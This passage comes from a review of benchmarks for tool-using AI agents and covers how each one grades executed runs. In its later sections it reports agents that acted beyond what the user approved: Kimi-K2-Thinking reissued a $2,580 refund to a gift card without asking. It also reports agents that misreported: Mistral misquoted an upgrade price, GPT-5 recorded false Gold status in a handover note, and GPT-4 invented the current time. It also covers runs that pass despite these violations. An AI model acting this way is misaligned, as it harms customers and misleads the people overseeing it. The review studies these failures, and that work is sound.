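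GPT-5.2 had the best pass^1 score, 25.5%, and no model's pass^4 exceeded 13.4%. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose to just 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the rules was only part of the problem. With no documents, models averaged about 2%. Two of the 97 tasks test whether an agent refrains from making things up when the information doesn't exist, and an agent can pass those without documents.

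Scores have risen quickly since then. Barres (2026), in *news*, put the best result at 37.4% in May. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max had reached 51.3% in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The benchmark has 97 tasks, so the difference between first and third place is less than one task.

The release also repaired many of the older tasks and added a version in which agents speak with the customer. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that text agents with reasoning completed about 85% of these tasks and text agents without it about 54%. Voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Many failed at the first step, because an agent that mishears a name or an email address can't identify the customer or complete the steps that follow.

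### ToolSandbox: required and forbidden events

The final state of a database can't show why a run failed or how far it got. Lu and colleagues at Apple addressed this in ToolSandbox by grading events during the run. The benchmark has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, mostly for a simulated phone.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message but the phone's cellular service is off. The user doesn't mention this, and the agent finds out when its first attempt fails. The scenario has four milestones, or events that must happen:

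1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

Milestones 1 and 2 can come in either order. For each milestone, the grader gives every step of the run a similarity score from 0 to 1. It then matches steps to milestones to get the highest average score without breaking the required order. Failed attempts and extra steps do not lower the score.

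Some scenarios also have minefields, which are events that must not happen. The final score is

score = milestone score × (1 if the minefield score is 0, otherwise 0)

so hitting a minefield wipes out everything else. In one scenario, the agent has to work out how far away a date is but has no tool that gives the current date. The right response is to admit this. GPT-4 invented the current time and called `timestamp_diff`, which was a minefield, and scored zero.

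Unlike a success rate, a milestone score gives partial credit. An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message would get about half the points. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* follows an earlier study in counting any run above 0.55 as a success. A run that completely misses one of four milestones can still count as a success under that rule, so the resulting success rates are much more lenient than τ-bench's pass^1.

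GPT-4o had the highest average score in the 2024 results, 73.0, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 69.2. Stronger models did not score higher on every type of task. On scenarios where one tool depends on a setting that another tool changes, GPT-4 scored 69.2 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6. GPT-4 tended to write dependent calls in parallel, for example sending the message before the service was on. On impossible tasks, the small Mistral-7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0. Mistral often wrote no tool calls, so it rarely hit a minefield. A model that fails to write calls also gets credit on BFCL's irrelevance questions.

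In October 2026, *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* used 207 of the scenarios to test ways of giving small models a memory of earlier runs. With GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, two of the memory methods were not significantly better than no memory.

### AppWorld: tests that also look for damage

AppWorld simulates everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. The agent writes code that calls the apps' functions, so one program can contain many calls. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models, reports 750 tasks based on 250 scenarios. The normal test set has 168 of these tasks, and a harder test set has 417, with apps and functions that do not appear in the training tasks. An average task involves 1.8 apps and 9.8 calls in about 50 lines of code.

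People wrote assertions for each task, which are conditions that the final database must meet. For the refund, one assertion could require $18.00 refunded on O-917. Others check for collateral changes, which are changes the task did not call for. This combines some of the flexibility of checking conditions with the strictness of comparing whole databases. If the refund assertion checks only the total, two payments of $9.00 can pass even where the shop records each one separately. An unwanted refund on O-881 still fails the check for collateral changes.

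The designs treat that unwanted refund differently:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the grader checks | If the model also refunds O-881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V3 multi-turn | 800 | System data and required calls after each turn | Fails |
| τ-bench retail and airline | 165 | Whole final database and required text | Fails |
| τ²-bench telecom | 114 | Chosen conditions at the end | Passes, unless a condition covers O-881 |
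| τ³-bench banking | 97 | Final database | Fails |
| ToolSandbox | 1,032 | Milestones and minefields | Keeps its score, unless this refund is a minefield |
| AppWorld | 750 | Chosen conditions and collateral changes | Fails |

### E-Bench: many exact changes at once

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well stronger models handle larger jobs. Its 323 tasks cover three Tencent products: the game *Honor of Kings*, the music service QQ Music and the video-conferencing service Tencent Meeting. The benchmark uses replicas of these products. A language model filled the replicas' databases with about 76,000 invented records, and the tools read and change only these records.

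The model receives one request and does not interact with a simulated user. For example, it may have to add all the unavailable songs among a user's favourites to a playlist, which requires going through the favourites, finding out which songs are unavailable, and adding each one. The reference solutions change 25 database rows on average and up to 221. The grader compares the model's changes with the reference changes and gives no partial credit, so missing one song fails the task.

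Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tasks with direct access to the databases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 then attempted them with the same access, and Zheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of the three reproduced the expected changes. GPT-5.5 was also evaluated on the final tasks, so the selection may have favoured it slightly.

Each of 11 models attempted every task three times. These six show the range:

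| Model | Average of three attempts | At least one success (pass@3) | Three successes (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.79% | 87.62% | 58.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.03% | 82.97% | 57.59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.78% | 84.33% | 50.81% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.10% | 80.50% | 52.32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.62% | 64.71% | 21.98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.47% | 53.56% | 17.34% |

Kimi-K3's percentages correspond to 190 tasks with three successes, 52 with two, 41 with one and 40 with none. It therefore solved 93 tasks at least once but not every time, more than twice as many as it never solved.

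Zheng and colleagues also let the models write Python programs that call the tools. The average number of separate calls per task fell from about 60 to 16, and every model's average score rose. Claude Opus 4.8 moved into first place with 81.11%, although it succeeded on all three attempts in only 68.66% of tasks. A program can loop through a thousand songs without skipping any, which removes many opportunities for error. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two sets of results may cover different tasks. For nine of the 11 models, the pass@3 and pass^3 figures with code fit a total of 284 tasks rather than 323.

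Several of these models already have successors, which would probably score higher. Outside researchers can't check this, because Zheng and colleagues keep the tasks and databases private to prevent companies from training on them. Zheng's group plans to extend the benchmark to live products.

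## Running the calls against live tools

In a simulated shop, the list of orders changes only when the model changes it. A live tool is a working service outside the benchmark's control, so it can go offline, require a log-in or return different answers from one day to the next. Tests with live tools are closer to real use, but a failed run doesn't necessarily mean that the model made a mistake.

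### Model, tool or harness

Suppose Ana's shop is a real service and the `refund` call gets no reply. The shop may have sent the money before the connection dropped. A model that repeats the call could pay Ana twice, while one that lists the orders again can first check whether the refund went through. The outage is a tool failure, but a double refund would be a model error unless the harness repeated the request by itself.

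Each difficulty that live services add needs the same kind of analysis:

| Difficulty | Failure outside the model | Failure by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ins | The harness has no valid key | It skips a log-in step that its tools offer |
| Rate limits | The harness sends too many requests at once | It repeats a call at once after a message to wait |
| Outages | The service is down | It reports success anyway, or ignores another tool that would work |
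| Long or messy outputs | The tool returns garbled text, or the harness cuts off the part that matters | It overlooks a value that it received |
| Changing answers | The grader's reference is out of date | It answers from memory instead of calling the tool |
| Changed interfaces | The harness shows an old schema | It misreads the new schema |
| Lasting side effects | The harness does not reset the account between runs | It changes the wrong record |

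Faults in the test harness are easy to mistake for server outages. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, describe an early attempt to repeat recorded runs on live servers. Nine of ten Wikipedia runs failed because the testers' own simultaneous requests had exceeded the rate limit.

### ToolBench and the decay of its services

*ToolLLM* (2023) introduced ToolBench, an early large test with live tools. Its 16,464 APIs came from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services, and covered 49 categories such as weather and shopping, according to *ToolGate* (2026). Language models wrote the tasks, the tested model called the real services, and ChatGPT judged the runs. ChatGPT agreed with human reviewers on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions and 80.3% of comparisons between two runs.

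Under one judging rule, a run passed if the model had tried all the APIs extensively and received nothing helpful, so an assistant that tried every tool while Ana's shop was offline would pass. That is fair to the assistant, but it means the pass rate no longer measures completed tasks.

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the original experiments months after ToolBench's release. The search method lets the model go back after a dead end and try another call. The model ToolLLaMA was trained on ToolBench's own data.

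| Model and method | Original pass rate | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, search | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, step by step | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 57.0% | 34.0% |

To see how many APIs still worked, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each one. Only 44.4% replied successfully, while 6.4% refused authorisation and 49.2% counted as unavailable.

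Of the 8,095 unavailable APIs, 4,247 failed because of errors in the harness's local processing of their documentation, which Guo and colleagues then fixed. About 3,600 APIs, or 22% of the collection, were unreachable or missing, or seemed to have changed their parameters. Some of these failures may have been GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes, because the survey sorted failures by keywords in the reply, such as "parameter", and a badly written call can produce the same message.

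The judge was also unstable. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo three times with each method on the same 200 tasks. The judge, a version of GPT-3.5, labeled 23 to 40 tasks unsolvable after the step-by-step runs and 54 to 68 after the search runs. Any task labeled unsolvable counted as a pass, whatever the answer. The pass rates ranged from 31.5% to 55%, but the judge classified only 8% to 11% of the answers in each run as solutions.

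This much noise could explain the small drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo with search, but not ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop. In a separate experiment with a better judge, Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of outages by disabling up to half of the working tools, and scores fell considerably.

### Replacing the services with stored and simulated replies

StableToolBench puts a virtual server between the model and the real services. It handles each call as follows.

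1. If an earlier run made the same call with the same arguments, the server returns the stored reply.
2. Otherwise, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible reply from the documentation and up to five stored examples.

The server then stores the new reply. With this system, disabling half the tools hardly changed the scores. GPT-4 Turbo with search solved 73.2% of the tasks with all the tools and 74.2% with half disabled.

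Guo and colleagues also used votes from three language models to remove tasks that looked unsolvable, which left 765 of 1,100. They replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge with GPT-4 Turbo, which raised accuracy from 68% to 74% on 50 answers that people had labelled. The new scores were much more repeatable but only a little more likely to be correct.

The simulator may also return a useful reply to a bad call, because GPT-4 Turbo is instructed to leave the error field empty and to produce useful content even if the stored examples are mostly error messages. Three people who compared real and simulated replies from 70 APIs could not reliably tell them apart, but a plausible reply may still differ from what the real service would have returned.

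A simulator trained on real replies can produce scores closer to those from live tools. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, MirrorAPI, on about 95,000 requests and replies from more than 7,000 APIs. These included about 10,000 calls that failed because of missing or incorrect parameters. On 158 new tasks, models scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real services, and much lower when GPT-4o simulated the tools.

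The 158 tasks used only working services, so the comparison does not cover outages. MirrorAPI does not simulate connection problems either. Its replies to successful calls were less accurate for APIs it had not seen in training. Those replies scored 35.6 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording from 0 to 100, compared with at least 74 for APIs it had seen.

StableToolBench remains in use. *ParaTool* (2026), for example, uses it to test a new way of teaching tools to models.

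### MCP servers that change

Newer benchmarks often call their tools through MCP, which standardises the messages but does not guarantee that a server stays running. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) nevertheless presents the protocol as a stable, unified interface that overcomes the unreliability of earlier APIs.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested remote MCP servers hosted on Smithery weekly for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The most common failure was a "bad request" reply, which can also mean that the server no longer accepted what the tester's program sent. In the published histories of 515 servers, the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%.

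To measure how such changes affect models, Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite the code of 123 servers that could run without private keys. The rewriting took up to five rounds, followed the kinds of change found in real version histories, and kept the original functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with two rewritten versions. An LLM judge scored each run from 1 to 10 on how well it completed its task.

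| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

In one task, the user wants to know which morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai have tickets. With the original tool, the model searched by city and found all the trains. The new description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The model looked up the codes, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains, and its score fell from 10 to 5.

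The call in this example was valid and used the right tool, as was typical of the three strongest models. Their planning errors and misread results each rose by about a third, while invalid calls and wrong tool choices did not increase significantly. Checking each call against its schema would have missed most of the additional errors. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions did the most harm, while removing tools made little difference.

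Each run started afresh with the current schemas, so the lower scores do not show that models carried over behaviour from earlier runs. The tasks also favoured the original servers, because Liu and colleagues had generated the tasks from those servers and checked that an agent could solve them there.

A test with real past versions of the servers supports this reading. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current servers and 6.63 with older ones. Liu and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that server changes hurt performance, but the newer servers gave the better score. The tasks probably just suit the version they were written for.

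### Grading when the right answer moves

A stored answer to a question about today's share price soon becomes wrong. One solution is to put a date in the question, as the web-search test in the fourth version of BFCL does. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* lists 200 such questions. The model searches the web through SerpAPI, a commercial service. Half of the questions are labeled "no snippet", which presumably means the search results omit text excerpts and the model has to open the pages.

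For one question in *bfcl v4 web search*, an online copy of the data, the model has to name the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, in the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. It must first identify the tea (Da Hong Pao) and then the country (China). The date keeps the correct answer fixed, although search results can change from day to day.

Even with a fixed date, the reference answer can be wrong. This record gives Zhang Yiming as the final answer but Zhong Shanshan as the result of the last step. At least one of them must be wrong for that date, and a model that answered Zhong Shanshan would probably be marked wrong. A model that searches the web could also find the stored answers in the copy.

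Another solution is to compute the answer at run time. For a question about Ana's latest order, the grader could call `list_orders` itself as soon as the run ends. This works if nothing has changed since the model's call. A share price may change between the two calls, so the grader would need to allow some difference, as BFCL's old executable tests did.

MCP benchmarks combine these ideas in different ways. MCP-Universe runs agents against live servers, and Kamiński and colleagues describe its scores as grounded in execution. MCP-Atlas adds distracting tools and gives partial credit for separate claims in an answer, so an answer with Ana's correct order number but the wrong total could earn half the credit. Deciding whether free text contains a claim usually takes an LLM judge, which can make mistakes. MCPMark is a stress test meant to show where agents fail, while LiveMCPBench tests whether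 they can find and combine tools in a large collection.

### DynamicMCPBench: grading the effects of a recorded run

For DynamicMCPBench, Kamiński and colleagues record a successful run and work out which effects any correct run should have, instead of storing a reference answer. Their program creates a task in four steps.

1. A language model reads the schemas of one or more live servers and writes a realistic goal.
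2. An agent pursues the goal on those servers, and the program records its calls and their results.
3. Another language model turns a successful run into a request without tool names and a list of checkpoints.
4. The program grades the recorded run against the checkpoints and discards the task if the run fails.

Some checkpoints require a successful call to any one of several interchangeable tools, often with certain arguments. Others require a particular value to appear in a result. A task can also have minefields, as in ToolSandbox, and rules about the order of events. Any server that can change data has to run in a sandbox, a closed copy where mistakes do no lasting harm.

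In one example, the user wants to compare the finances of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The recorded agent got a year of share prices with `download`. A model that uses `get_price_history` for the same period also passes that checkpoint. The task remains usable when share prices change.

This design is more flexible than a fixed list of calls, but less flexible than the word "effect" suggests, because 84.5% of the checkpoints that require a call accept only one tool. Kamiński and colleagues state that they never grade the final answer, yet the last checkpoint in their example checks the closing message for words such as "Apple" and "balance sheet".

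The program answers the tested model's calls with recorded results rather than sending them to the live servers, so every model gets the same data. If a call is similar enough to a recorded one, the model gets the recorded result. A slightly wrong argument could therefore return the right data and go unnoticed unless a checkpoint tests that argument. A call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so a model that finds a completely new solution fails.

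Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. Qwen3.7-Max solved the most, 51.2%, followed by GLM-5.1 with 50.3%. Thirty-one percent of the tasks were not solved by any model. The average success rate fell from 39% on chains of one or two tools to 13% on chains of five or more. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test were the small GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so these results do not show the limit of current AI.

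The grader is also much too strict. People reviewed the results of Qwen3.6-35B, the best of the models that ran locally, and compared their own verdicts with the grader's:

| | Reviewer passes the run | Reviewer fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes the run | 488 | 26 |
| Grader fails the run | 230 | 231 |

A pass from this grader is reliable, but reviewers overturned half of its failing grades. They passed 74% of the runs, while the grader passed 53%. The agreement of 0.76 is among the reviewers, though the paper's summary cites it as evidence that the scoring is reliable. The study covered only one model, so it is unclear whether the grader's strictness affects all models equally.

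The tasks were also faulty in 104 of the 750 cases, where even the recorded run did not meet all the requirements, because Kamiński and colleagues created those tasks before they enforced the check in step 4. Leaving them out raised every model's score by about six points and did not change the models' ranking.

Another experiment separates the model's errors from the harness's failure to supply the necessary tools. In the main test, the harness gives the model the necessary tools plus eight others. For 150 of the tasks, Kamiński and colleagues had a search program choose eight tools from a catalogue of 1,168. MiniMax-M3's success rate on single attempts fell from 44% to 24%. The search had found all the necessary tools for only 48% of the tasks, and the model could solve hardly any of the rest. When the harness showed all 1,168 tools, the success rate was 36%, so distraction by a long list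 lowered it by only eight points, compared with 20 for missing tools.

Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs on the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned exactly the same result as before, and nearly all the others worked but returned something different. The remaining 0.4% failed because of a known change to the interface or the loss of stored data. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those failures were permanent, the share of broken calls would be 26%.

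Servers for software development returned identical results 90% of the time, but those for science and health did so only 19% of the time. A benchmark that compares live replies with old ones would therefore penalise models more on some subjects than on others, even if they used the tools equally well.

### Tools that run locally

In *MCPAgentBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used local servers because unstable remote servers can make results hard to reproduce. They collected definitions of more than 20,000 MCP tools and rebuilt 141 as small local servers. A language model wrote mock code for each tool, and experts corrected it. The rebuilt tools keep the names and parameters of the real ones but don't connect to real services.

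The calls run, but the grader doesn't check their effects. It compares the model's calls with a single reference solution, much as BFCL does, and checks the arguments only when just one set is correct. The benchmark still shows that tasks get harder as they require more calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best overall score, finished 97% of everyday tasks that needed one tool and 68% of those that needed several. In professional subjects, the figures were 90% and 40%.

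A second score also requires the model to make calls in parallel where the reference does. GPT-5 scored zero on tasks with two parallel calls, although by the first measure it had completed 74% of the everyday ones and 56% of the professional ones. It evidently made the right calls one after the other, which is slower but would still get Ana her refund.

Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) built *Live API-Bench* with real data instead of mock code. They started with questions people had written about 11 databases, each question paired with a database query that gives the answer. They then built three versions of the tools that could produce the same answers. The completion rate is the share of questions for which the model's calls returned the correct answer.

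| Version | Tools | Calls per question | Best rate without feedback | Best rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 7 general tools | 2.7 | 7% | 15% |
| SEL | 1,256 narrower tools | 2.9 | 16% | 17% |
| REST | 1,250 highly specific tools | 1 | 47% | 50% |

The 7% is DeepSeek-V3's result. Of the calls it wrote for SLOT, 82% named the correct function in the correct position. But it wrote only 54% of the required calls, and where it chose the right function, only 67% of the arguments were right. To find certain schools, for example, a model may have to filter the data twice and then retrieve one column. If it filters by the wrong column, it gets the wrong schools even though all three functions are correct.

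In the tests with feedback, the model could see each result before it wrote the next call. GPT-4o's rate on SLOT rose from 3% to 15%, but it got stuck repeating a step in about half of the runs. REST needs only one call, so the difficulty of sequencing calls cannot explain its low scores. Choosing among 125 tools per question was part of the difficulty. With 90% of the tools removed, GPT-4o completed 71% with feedback. All these models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

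The APIs are "live" only in the sense that a model can call them during the test. They run on the tester's own computer, read fixed databases and cannot change any data. Like BFCL's "live" questions, they don't rely on outside services that can change.

### Realism and repeatability

These designs keep different parts of the real world and hold different parts still:

| Benchmark | What answers the model's calls | What can change between tests |
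|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Real services | Availability, interfaces and data |
| StableToolBench | Stored replies, real services or a simulator | The store, the services and the simulator |
| BFCL V4 web search | A real search service | Search results and web pages |
| DynamicMCPBench | Recorded results | Nothing, until someone makes new recordings |
| MCPEvol-Bench | Local copies of real servers | Any outside data that the servers fetch |
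| MCPAgentBench | Mock code | Nothing |
| Live API-Bench | Local programs and fixed databases | Nothing |

Recorded and local tools make it much easier to compare a model tested today with one tested last year, but the test may never show whether a model waits after reaching a rate limit or checks an order before repeating a refund. Live tools can show this, but to compare models fairly, testers then have to run them at about the same time and separate the tool's failures from the model's.

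Scores from a simulator are repeatable only if both the simulator and the judge stay the same. ToolLLaMA with search scored 46.6% on StableToolBench in 2024 and 22.9% in 2025. The model had not changed, but Guo and colleagues had replaced both the simulator and the judge between the two tests. The difference is as large as the drop that had led them to replace ToolBench's live services.

Deliberately adding failures to simulated tools, as Guo and colleagues suggest, can restore some realism without live services. In the refund task, the harness could process the first `refund` call in every run but withhold the reply. The grader could then check whether Ana received $18.00 once or twice.

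## Where the scores of executed runs mislead

The score of an executed run can mislead for two reasons. An agent can reach the right data while acting improperly along the way, for example by charging a customer more than the customer agreed to pay. Finding this requires a closer look at the trajectory. The grader can also be wrong, because its target contains a mistake or its comparison is too strict. Detecting that requires a separate judgment, usually from people who read the same runs.

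### Success after a failed call

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, propose a way to tell clean runs from runs that went wrong and recovered. They count a call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its schema, every value it refers to exists, and the environment accepts the call in its current state. A program replays the calls in order and applies these rules, with no reference sequence and no LLM judge. They then use three measures:

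- **First-error depth** is the position of the first call that fails. A run of T calls in which nothing fails gets the value T + 1.
- **Trajectory executability rate (TER)** is the share of runs in which no call fails.
- **Recovery rate** is the share of runs with at least one failed call that still complete the task.

In one example, an agent has to remove a contact from a phone. It gives the tool a phone number instead of the contact's stored ID, and the tool rejects the call. The agent then searches for the number, gets the ID and removes the contact. The first-error depth is 1, so the run lowers the TER, but it also counts as a recovery. A check of the final data gives this run the same grade as one in which the agent looked up the ID first.

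The overall success rate combines the two kinds of run:

P(success) = q × s + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the TER, s is the share of clean runs that complete the task, and r is the recovery rate. In one test, Llama-4 Maverick attempted 200 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, writing a plan for each and then following it. Only ten runs were clean, and all ten succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded as well:

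0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74

The success rate was therefore 74% with a TER of 5%, and 93% of the successes came after a failed call.

Rezaeian and colleagues compared four ways of running the same model. In the last one, a language model checks the plan against the schemas and the known data before the agent makes any call, and sends it back for revision if something is wrong. GPT-5.4 had these results on the 200 BFCL tasks:

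| Method | TER | Runs with a failed call | Recovery rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.69 | 61 | 0% | 61% |
| Plan written but not enforced | 0.78 | 44 | 0% | 78% |
| Plan followed without a check | 0.47 | 106 | 88% | 94% |
| Plan checked, then followed | 0.94 | 12 | 0% | 94% |

The last two methods have the same success rate, but more than half of the runs with an unchecked plan contained a failed call, compared with 6% of those with a checked plan.

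GPT-5.4's recovery rates are hard to believe as a measure of its skill. It recovered in none of the 105 runs with a failed call under the first two methods, but in about 93 of 106 such runs when it followed an unchecked plan. The other two models in the study show the same pattern on BFCL. Rezaeian and colleagues do not explain the difference. An unchecked plan may lead to early calls that fail harmlessly, or the methods may be logged differently.

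The planning study's success rates are also surprisingly high. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, reached 96% with a checked plan on a sample that includes BFCL's harder variants. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports 77% for the much newer Claude Opus 4.7 on the base variant with BFCL's own grader. The planning study's success measure is probably more lenient than BFCL's check after every turn.

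On τ³-bench, checking the plan did not consistently help. Rezaeian and colleagues ran all 164 of its airline and retail tasks once with each method. GPT-5.4's TER was between 0.93 and 0.95 with every method. Its success rate was 46% with a checked plan and 51% with an unchecked one, a difference well within the margin of error. Llama-4 did slightly worse with a checked plan than with any other method.

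A further experiment started every run of a task from the same plan. With GPT-5.4 as the checker and up to five versions of the plan, the TER rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 3.0) and the success rate didn't change. Each task took almost three minutes longer. A possible reason for the lack of clear improvement is that BFCL fixes the user's messages in advance, while a τ³-bench customer can say something that makes the plan outdated. Rezaeian and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

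A run with no failed calls can still leave the task incomplete. In the same results, GPT-5.4 without a plan made no failed calls in 155 of the 164 τ³-bench runs, but about 55% of those 155 runs did not complete the task.

### When a rejected call matters

Many rejected calls are harmless exploration. The first attempt in the contact example left the phone unchanged, and an agent that tries to refund $42.50 on O-917 loses only a little time when the shop refuses. But the refund attempt is harmless only because the shop has a rule against it. In a shop that accepts any amount, the same call would pay Ana $24.50 too much. A high recovery rate therefore depends partly on the tools' safeguards, and an agent that relies on rejections to find its mistakes could do much worse with more permissive tools.

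It also matters whether the call was meant to change anything. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, compared τ-bench runs with successful reference runs and counted how many data-changing calls and how many read-only calls each had. In the airline tasks, every extra or missing data-changing call cut GPT-5's odds of success by 87%, and every extra or missing read-only call cut them by only 4%. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 96% and 19%. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

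Part of this contrast comes from the grading, because an extra change to the data usually leaves the database different from the target. The analysis also doesn't separate rejected changes from successful ones. Still, repeating a payment costs money and does more harm than repeating a lookup, which usually just takes extra time.

Sometimes an agent's repair of a rejected call does more harm than the call itself. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes two τ-bench runs in which Kimi-K2-Thinking changed a customer's flights and had to issue a refund. In both runs, Kimi wrongly offered to refund the money to a travel certificate, and the customer chose that option. When the tool rejected the call, Kimi repeated it with the customer's gift card without asking. The refunds were $2,580 and $414.

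Both runs received full marks because the reference calls also use the gift card. In the first case, the simulated customer was instructed to accept a refund to the original payment method, which was that card. Kimi had no access to this information, and the airline's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation.

A repaired call deserves attention if it could have changed something before it failed, or if the correction goes beyond what the user approved. Neither is normally a concern when a search contains a misspelled name, but payments, bookings and messages to other people can raise both problems, especially on live services, where an error message can arrive after the money has moved.

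### Right data, broken rules

Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark but breaks at least one of six requirements. The agent must follow the policy, describe the policy correctly, report data accurately, do what it claims to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts using the policy and the expected result.

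| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed with no violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and domain, between 27% and 78% of the passes were corrupt, meaning that the run passed despite a violation. In retail, Mistral ranked above Kimi by the ordinary score but below it once violations counted. No model had more than a 24% chance of completing a task four times in a row without a violation.

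The models also failed in different ways. In the airline tasks, Kimi's most common violation was misstating the policy, Mistral's was misreporting data, and GPT-5's was taking actions the policy did not allow.

Some of the violations are serious. In one run, Mistral wrongly quoted $69 for a cabin upgrade, the customer agreed, and the airline charged $209. The final database was correct, so Mistral got full marks. Cao and colleagues also say Mistral invented the original fare of $131, but that figure was probably right, because the new fare of $340 minus $131 is exactly the $209 charged.

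In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, and then wrote "Gold member" in its handover note to a human colleague. The database check doesn't cover such notes, so this run passed as well.

Other violations are much milder. In one run, Kimi's reply to a customer gave the rule that basic economy tickets cannot be modified but left out an exception for cabin upgrades. That run counts as corrupt just as the run with the $209 charge does, so the percentages mix overcharging with incomplete explanations. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work weight violations by risk.

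Human reviewers checked all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. They didn't search the unflagged passes for violations in the same way, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have raised its score.

The simulator caused at least one confirmed case. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a non-refundable ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new flight for $186. The simulated customer accepted in the same message that ended the conversation, so GPT-5 could not book it. The run passed because the database was unchanged. If GPT-5 had booked the flight, as the airline's policy allows, the database comparison would have failed it. Mistral promised to cancel the ticket, which the rules forbid, and passed the same task because the conversation ended before it could do so.

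### Passing by doing nothing, and failing because of the reference

Tasks whose correct result is an unchanged database are easy to pass by accident. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that stops immediately scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. The airline score is higher than GPT-4o's original 35.2%. When the airline won't refund a booking, for example, the grader could prevent accidental passes by also requiring the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer so.

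Mistakes in the references cause the opposite error, in which correct runs fail. Cuadron and colleagues checked every retail and airline task in τ-bench by hand and concluded that faulty references limited scores to about 92% on retail and 70% on airline. One retail reference exchanges a product for the identical product, although the policy requires a different option. One airline reference sends a $150 certificate to a customer who didn't change or cancel the flight, but the policy allows compensation only if the customer does so.

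The instructions were also often too vague. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks, they didn't give the simulated customer a detail that could decide the grade. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the benchmark accepts only one of them.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and released them as τ-Bench Verified. The corrections changed the ranking on the airline tasks:

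| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first, so the faults affected some models' scores more than others. The corrections also made the instructions more precise, so some of the gain may come from easier conversations rather than better grading.

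### An audit of four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of automatic grades with human ones. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks, reading the request, the calls, the results and the final message, which took about 11 minutes of work per run. They disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

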